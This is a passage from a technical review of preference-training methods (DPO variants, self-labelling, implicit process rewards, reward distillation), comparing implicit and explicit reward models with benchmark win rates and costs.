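The policy can move because the reference model changes. A DPO policy is already optimal for its own implicit reward relative to the old reference model, so retraining it with the same reward, reference model and $\beta$ would ideally change nothing. When the policy itself becomes the reference, the optimum multiplies each probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ a second time. An ideal round without the length penalty or the original pairs would therefore have the same effect as halving $\beta$.

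This also means that self-labelling amplifies any error in the reward. In the first round, the responses that the uncorrected implicit reward scored highest were on average 1,031 characters longer than those it scored lowest. DICE sets the length penalty so that this difference is close to zero. With neither the penalty nor the original pairs, a round of self-labelling raised Zephyr 7B's length-corrected win rate only from 12.7% to 13.3%. Adding the penalty raised it to 18.9%, so most of the gain depended on correcting the reward.

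The full method did better than two alternatives that also use no outside feedback. One continued DPO on the original pairs, and the other prompted the model to grade its own responses. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Training | Zephyr 7B, round 1 | Zephyr 7B, round 2 | Llama 3 8B, round 1 | Llama 3 8B, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More DPO on the original pairs | 13.4% | 5.0% | 20.2% | 21.0% |
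| Labels from the model's own grades | 15.4% | 14.1% | 20.3% | 21.8% |
| DICE | 19.0% | 20.7% | 25.1% | 27.6% |

Llama 3 8B started at 18.2%. Chen, Liu and colleagues saw no continuous improvement beyond three rounds.

They also report that the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of 500 pairs, compared with 62.4% for an explicit reward model trained on the same data. This seems to contradict Lin and colleagues, who found that explicit labels worked better in iterative DPO. But the 500 pairs came from the dataset DICE built, so each contained the responses that the length-adjusted implicit reward ranked highest and lowest. The test therefore used pairs that this reward scored far apart, whether or not the explicit model did. A test on random pairs of the policy's responses would be fairer.

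### Step rewards without step labels

A single score at the end of a long mathematical solution doesn't show which step went wrong. A *process reward model* scores each step, but normally needs a label for each one. These labels can come from sampling several continuations from every step and counting how many reach the right answer. With ten steps and eight continuations from each, this takes 80 continuations per problem.

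An implicit reward doesn't need step labels, because a log-ratio is already a sum over tokens. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a log-ratio reward on whole solutions marked right or wrong, then used each step's part of the sum as its reward. The running total up to any step is the soft Q-value described in the section on whether a reward is easier to learn than a policy.

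In that section's arithmetic example, people judged only the final answer, but method A still scored higher than method B because the reference model was more often right after A. A step's score therefore depends on how well the *reference model* would finish the solution, so a sound method can score badly if that model is poor at using it.

Yuan, Li and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of 33,000 math problems from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and initialized the reward from the same model. They tested the reward by having it choose among solutions from three language models, scoring each solution by its worst step. It did better than their version of Math-Shepherd, which labels steps by sampling continuations, even though collecting those labels took 38.8 times as much computation as training a reward on whole solutions. Adding more solutions per problem helped more than adding problems,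 and adding Math-Shepherd's step labels gave no further improvement.

One version of the method needs no pairs. It treats $\sigma(\hat r_\theta)$ as the predicted chance that a solution is right and fits it to the labels with a cross-entropy loss. This helps when a model's attempts at a problem are all right or all wrong, but the predicted chances are hard to interpret. If the reference model solves a problem half the time, training can at most double the total probability of right solutions. At $\beta=0.05$, their average reward can then be no higher than 0.035, which corresponds to a predicted chance of 51%. The reward can still rank solutions well, because the rewards of wrong solutions can fall much further than those of right solutions can rise.

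The networks' ability to choose solutions with this kind of reward did not carry over to solving problems themselves. Only one network became better at solving problems, and it was the worst at choosing solutions. This agrees with the Hamiltonian-cycle experiment and suggests using such a network to score another policy's answers instead of generating answers with it.

PRIME does this during reinforcement learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the policy writes several responses to each prompt, and PRIME uses the outcome labels for that batch to update a separate log-ratio reward model. The advantage combines this model's token rewards with the outcome, using the other responses to the same prompt as a baseline. The reward model therefore has the form of a policy, but it doesn't share weights with the policy being trained, and it keeps adapting to new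 responses.

Dense rewards also give a policy new ways to exploit the reward. According to the same survey, PURE, another method with step rewards, was motivated by a problem with the usual approach, which credits each step with the sum of all later rewards. Summing accumulates the errors in those rewards and lets a policy gain from steps that wrongly score high.

### Weighting tokens during DPO

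Se-DPO uses token rewards inside DPO. Ordinary DPO adds up the log-ratios of all tokens with equal weight, although a single wrong number can matter more than many filler words. After a short period of ordinary DPO, Se-DPO uses a tiny network to give each token a weight based on the size of its log-ratio and the reference model's uncertainty at that position. The code rescales the weights to average 1 within each response, and the DPO loss uses the weighted sum of the log-ratios.

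The weights keep changing during training because the token rewards do. Zhao and colleagues found that of the tokens with the largest rewards early in DPO training, only 56% were still in that group late in training. When they computed the weights once and froze them, the method did only slightly better than DPO. The results below are for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Win rates are not corrected for length, and MT-Bench ratings are out of 10. PairRM and ArmoRM are reward models that labelled the training pairs.

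| Labels | Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM | DPO | 41.7% | 30.4% | 8.0 |
| PairRM | Se-DPO | 47.2% | 42.6% | 7.4 |
| ArmoRM | DPO | 40.8% | 36.2% | 8.2 |
| ArmoRM | Se-DPO | 50.6% | 43.3% | 6.9 |

Longer answers don't explain the whole gain, since Se-DPO with ArmoRM labels still led DPO by 47.4% to 38.2% after a correction for length. But the lower MT-Bench ratings are a reason for caution. With PairRM labels, Se-DPO averaged 9.6 for writing and only 3.9 for mathematics.

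The weights also make the relationship between reward and policy less exact. Zhao and colleagues note that the normalizing terms no longer cancel exactly, so their loss only approximates the underlying objective. The weighting network trains on the same loss as the policy, so it can reduce that loss by enlarging existing reward differences without changing any response's probability.

### One network with two outputs

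A reward model can share weights with a language model without using response probabilities as the score. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang et al., 2024) adds a scoring layer to a language model but keeps the layer that predicts tokens. Training combines the usual Bradley–Terry loss on the scores with a text-generation loss on the same responses. The text-generation loss is meant to protect the hidden states, which a newly initialized scoring layer can distort early in training. Yang et al. report better accuracy on unfamiliar data and less overoptimization when a policy trains against the reward.

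This suggests that sharing weights can help a reward model. The score comes from a hidden state rather than from the response's token probabilities, so it avoids the sensitivity to wording that Razin et al. found. However, Yang et al. used the text-generation loss to improve the reward model, not to produce a policy for users. If developers kept training the same network as a policy, each update to the shared layers could also change the scores, so they would need to freeze a copy to keep the reward fixed.

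### Models that judge their own answers

A model can also judge answers in words, with no new layer. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a model first learns from examples of instruction following and of evaluation. It then writes responses, grades them in reply to a prompt, and trains with DPO on the resulting preference pairs. The grade isn't a function of the response's probability, so a model can give a high grade to an answer it would rarely write. But both abilities depend on the same weights, so training the policy can change how the model grades.

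Prompted grades were the weaker source of labels in the DICE experiments. The model had to grade responses with a whole number from 0 to 5, and Chen, Liu and colleagues suspect that this scale was too coarse to separate good responses. The model also had not been trained as a judge and relied on its general ability to follow instructions.

Training a judge helps, though a scoring layer may still work better. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) compared three models at predicting a larger language model's choices. An explicit reward model got 82.4% right, a specially trained judge 68.3%, and a judge that was only prompted 52.2%. The judges used Gemma 2B and may have started from a different model than the explicit reward model did, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of output format.

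Recent work has extended self-judging to individual reasoning steps. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a method in which a model evaluates the reasoning it writes, and cites evidence from Feng et al. (2025) that reinforcement learning can teach models to judge steps without separate training. In mathematics, developers can at least check these judgements against final answers, but open-ended requests have no such check for mistakes that the model fails to recognise in its own work.

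### Passing a separate reward back to the policy

Developers can train an explicit reward model and then train the policy on its scores with a simple supervised loss instead of PPO. The two networks may start from the same checkpoint but share no weights afterwards.

Reward distillation, which Fisch et al. (2024) proposed, trains the policy to reproduce the explicit model's reward differences:

$$\Big(\big[\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big]-\big[r_\phi(x,y_1)-r_\phi(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2.$$

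If the explicit model scores one response a point higher than another, the loss is lowest when the implicit reward for that response is also a point higher. Ordinary DPO with a single label would keep widening the gap between the two implicit rewards.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai's method, DP3O, distils probabilities instead. An explicit model first estimates the chance $\hat p$ that people would choose the preferred response. The policy then trains towards a mixture of this estimate and the original label, $(1-\alpha)\hat p+\alpha$. If $\hat p$ is 73% and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the target is 87%, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.9. At $\alpha=1$ the method is the same as DPO.

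They tested these methods with Pythia 2.8B on the Anthropic dialogues. A larger "gold" reward model labelled the pairs and judged the results. The table gives average win rates against the starting model's responses and the dataset's preferred responses, including runs in which the researchers flipped some of the labels:

| Training | Original labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
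| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 hours |
| Reward distillation | 64.6% | 55.3% | 37.8% | 1.54 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO with explicit labels | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 hours |

With the original labels, DP3O recovered only about half of the gap to iterative DPO, though Zhang, Zhou and Cai describe the two as comparable. DP3O is more useful when labels are noisy. With 45% of labels flipped, iterative DPO's final policy lost to its starting model in 83% of comparisons. So a separate reward model trained on bad labels can do more damage than DPO, because the policy learns from more wrong labels with each round of fresh responses.

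The same study nearly makes the comparison of reward forms proposed in the previous section. It ran iterative DPO with labels from each kind of reward. The final win rate was 72.7% with explicit labels and 66.8% with implicit ones, compared with 63.3% for ordinary DPO. The form of the reward therefore accounts for 5.9 of the 9.4 points that iterative DPO with explicit labels gained over ordinary DPO. Lin and colleagues' results give a similar share. With explicit probabilities instead of hard labels, iterative training reached 74.3%.

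The study may exaggerate the difference, because it lists a learning rate for the explicit model ten times as high as the policy's and uses a gold reward that is itself an explicit model to judge the results. The dataset was also small, with 4,700 training prompts, and explicit rewards should help most when data is limited.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai suggest that the implicit reward does worse because it is too flexible. They trained both kinds of reward on random labels for three passes through the data. The implicit reward learned the labels almost perfectly, while the explicit one stayed close to chance. This shows that an implicit reward can memorize noise more quickly, but the explicit model might also memorize it with longer training or other settings.

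Distillation helped larger models modestly. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 15.1% with DPO to 17.6% with DP3O for Mistral 7B, and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama 3 8B. Meng and colleagues reached 21.5% and 22.0% with SimPO in nearly the same set-up. On this benchmark, changing how the implicit reward handles length helped more than adding an explicit teacher, but a developer could do both.

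### Turning scores into a target distribution

Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *DDO-RM*, use the explicit scores more directly. For each prompt, they take a set of candidate responses and convert the policy's average log-probabilities into shares $p_i$ that add up to 1. With $r_i$ as the explicit score of candidate $i$, $\eta$ as a step size and $\tau$ as a temperature, the target shares are

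$$q_i\;\propto\;p_i\,e^{\eta r_i/\tau}.$$

A cross-entropy loss then trains the policy to match $q$. If two candidates start with equal shares, their scores differ by one point, and $\eta/\tau$ is 1, the target gives 73% to the higher-scoring candidate and 27% to the other.

This is the formula for the optimal KL-regularized policy, restricted to the candidates and with the current policy in place of the reference model. Because each update starts from the latest shares, the target keeps moving toward the best candidate as long as the scores differ, with no fixed reference model to limit how far it moves over many steps. The loss also compares the candidates only with one another, so, like DPO's loss, it does not determine how much probability moves to responses outside the set.

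The evidence so far is slight. On Pythia 410M, DDO-RM ranked 56.0% of held-out pairs correctly and DPO 52.4%. The test used only two candidates per prompt and didn't evaluate any generated text. DDO-RM also used a reward model, which DPO did not. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues say the fair comparison would be between DDO-RM and PPO with the same reward model, which they haven't run yet. They also warn that the method depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, so a badly scaled reward model could distort its training.

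### Rewards from an unrelated model

Developers often combine DPO-style training with a separate reward model. The instruct models in the SimPO study and all the models in the Se-DPO study were trained on their own responses, labeled by PairRM or ArmoRM. The best result in the SimPO study, a rise from 51.1% to 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2 for Gemma 2 9B, used ArmoRM. So even when the reward exists only in the policy's probabilities during training, much of its information may come from a separate reward model.

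The choice of reward model can matter as much as the choice of loss. In the Se-DPO study, replacing PairRM with ArmoRM raised ordinary DPO's score by 5.8 points on Arena-Hard but lowered it by 0.9 points on AlpacaEval 2.

### Costs, testing and replacement

The table compares what each design requires. It counts only full-sized networks and assumes that developers don't store any scores or log-probabilities in advance.

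| Design | Networks in memory while the policy trains | Work besides training the policy | Can developers test the reward before the policy learns from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 1 | None | No |
| DPO, Se-DPO | 2 | None | No |
| DICE | 2 | Generating and scoring responses each round | Yes, between rounds |
| Self-judging with DPO | 2 | Generating and grading responses each round | Yes, between rounds |
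| DDO-RM | 2 | Training a reward model | Yes |
| Reward distillation, DP3O | 3 | Training a reward model | Yes |
| PRIME | At least 3 | Generating responses and updating the reward throughout | Only in part, because the reward keeps changing |
| PPO | 4 | Training a reward model, then generating responses throughout | Yes |

Storing results in advance reduces many of these differences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that dropping the reference model saves 70 to 140 GB of memory for a model with 70 billion parameters, but DPO can also avoid using that memory by caching the reference model's log-probabilities. Meng and colleagues found that dropping the reference model saved only about 10% of memory and 20% of time, even compared with a standard DPO implementation. Distillation on fixed responses can also cache the explicit reward model's scores, so the main extra requirement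 is the time to train that model.

Scoring new responses with an implicit reward takes more compute, because each response must pass through both the trained network and the reference model. Yuan, Li and colleagues found that they could leave out the reference model with little or no loss of accuracy if the implicit reward was trained from a model that had already had preference training. The extra pass also matters less when a much larger model generates the responses.

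Developers can freeze any of these rewards by saving a copy of the networks that compute it. They can also easily combine rewards that are used only to score or label responses. For example, they can average several explicit models, or subtract a length penalty from an implicit reward, as DICE does. The adjusted implicit reward no longer matches the policy that produced it, and it affects behaviour only through further training.

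If a test reveals a fault in the reward, such as a preference for long answers, developers with a separate reward model can correct its scores and repeat only the last stage of training. With DPO, they have to change the data or the loss and retrain the policy, which contains the reward, before they can test the correction.
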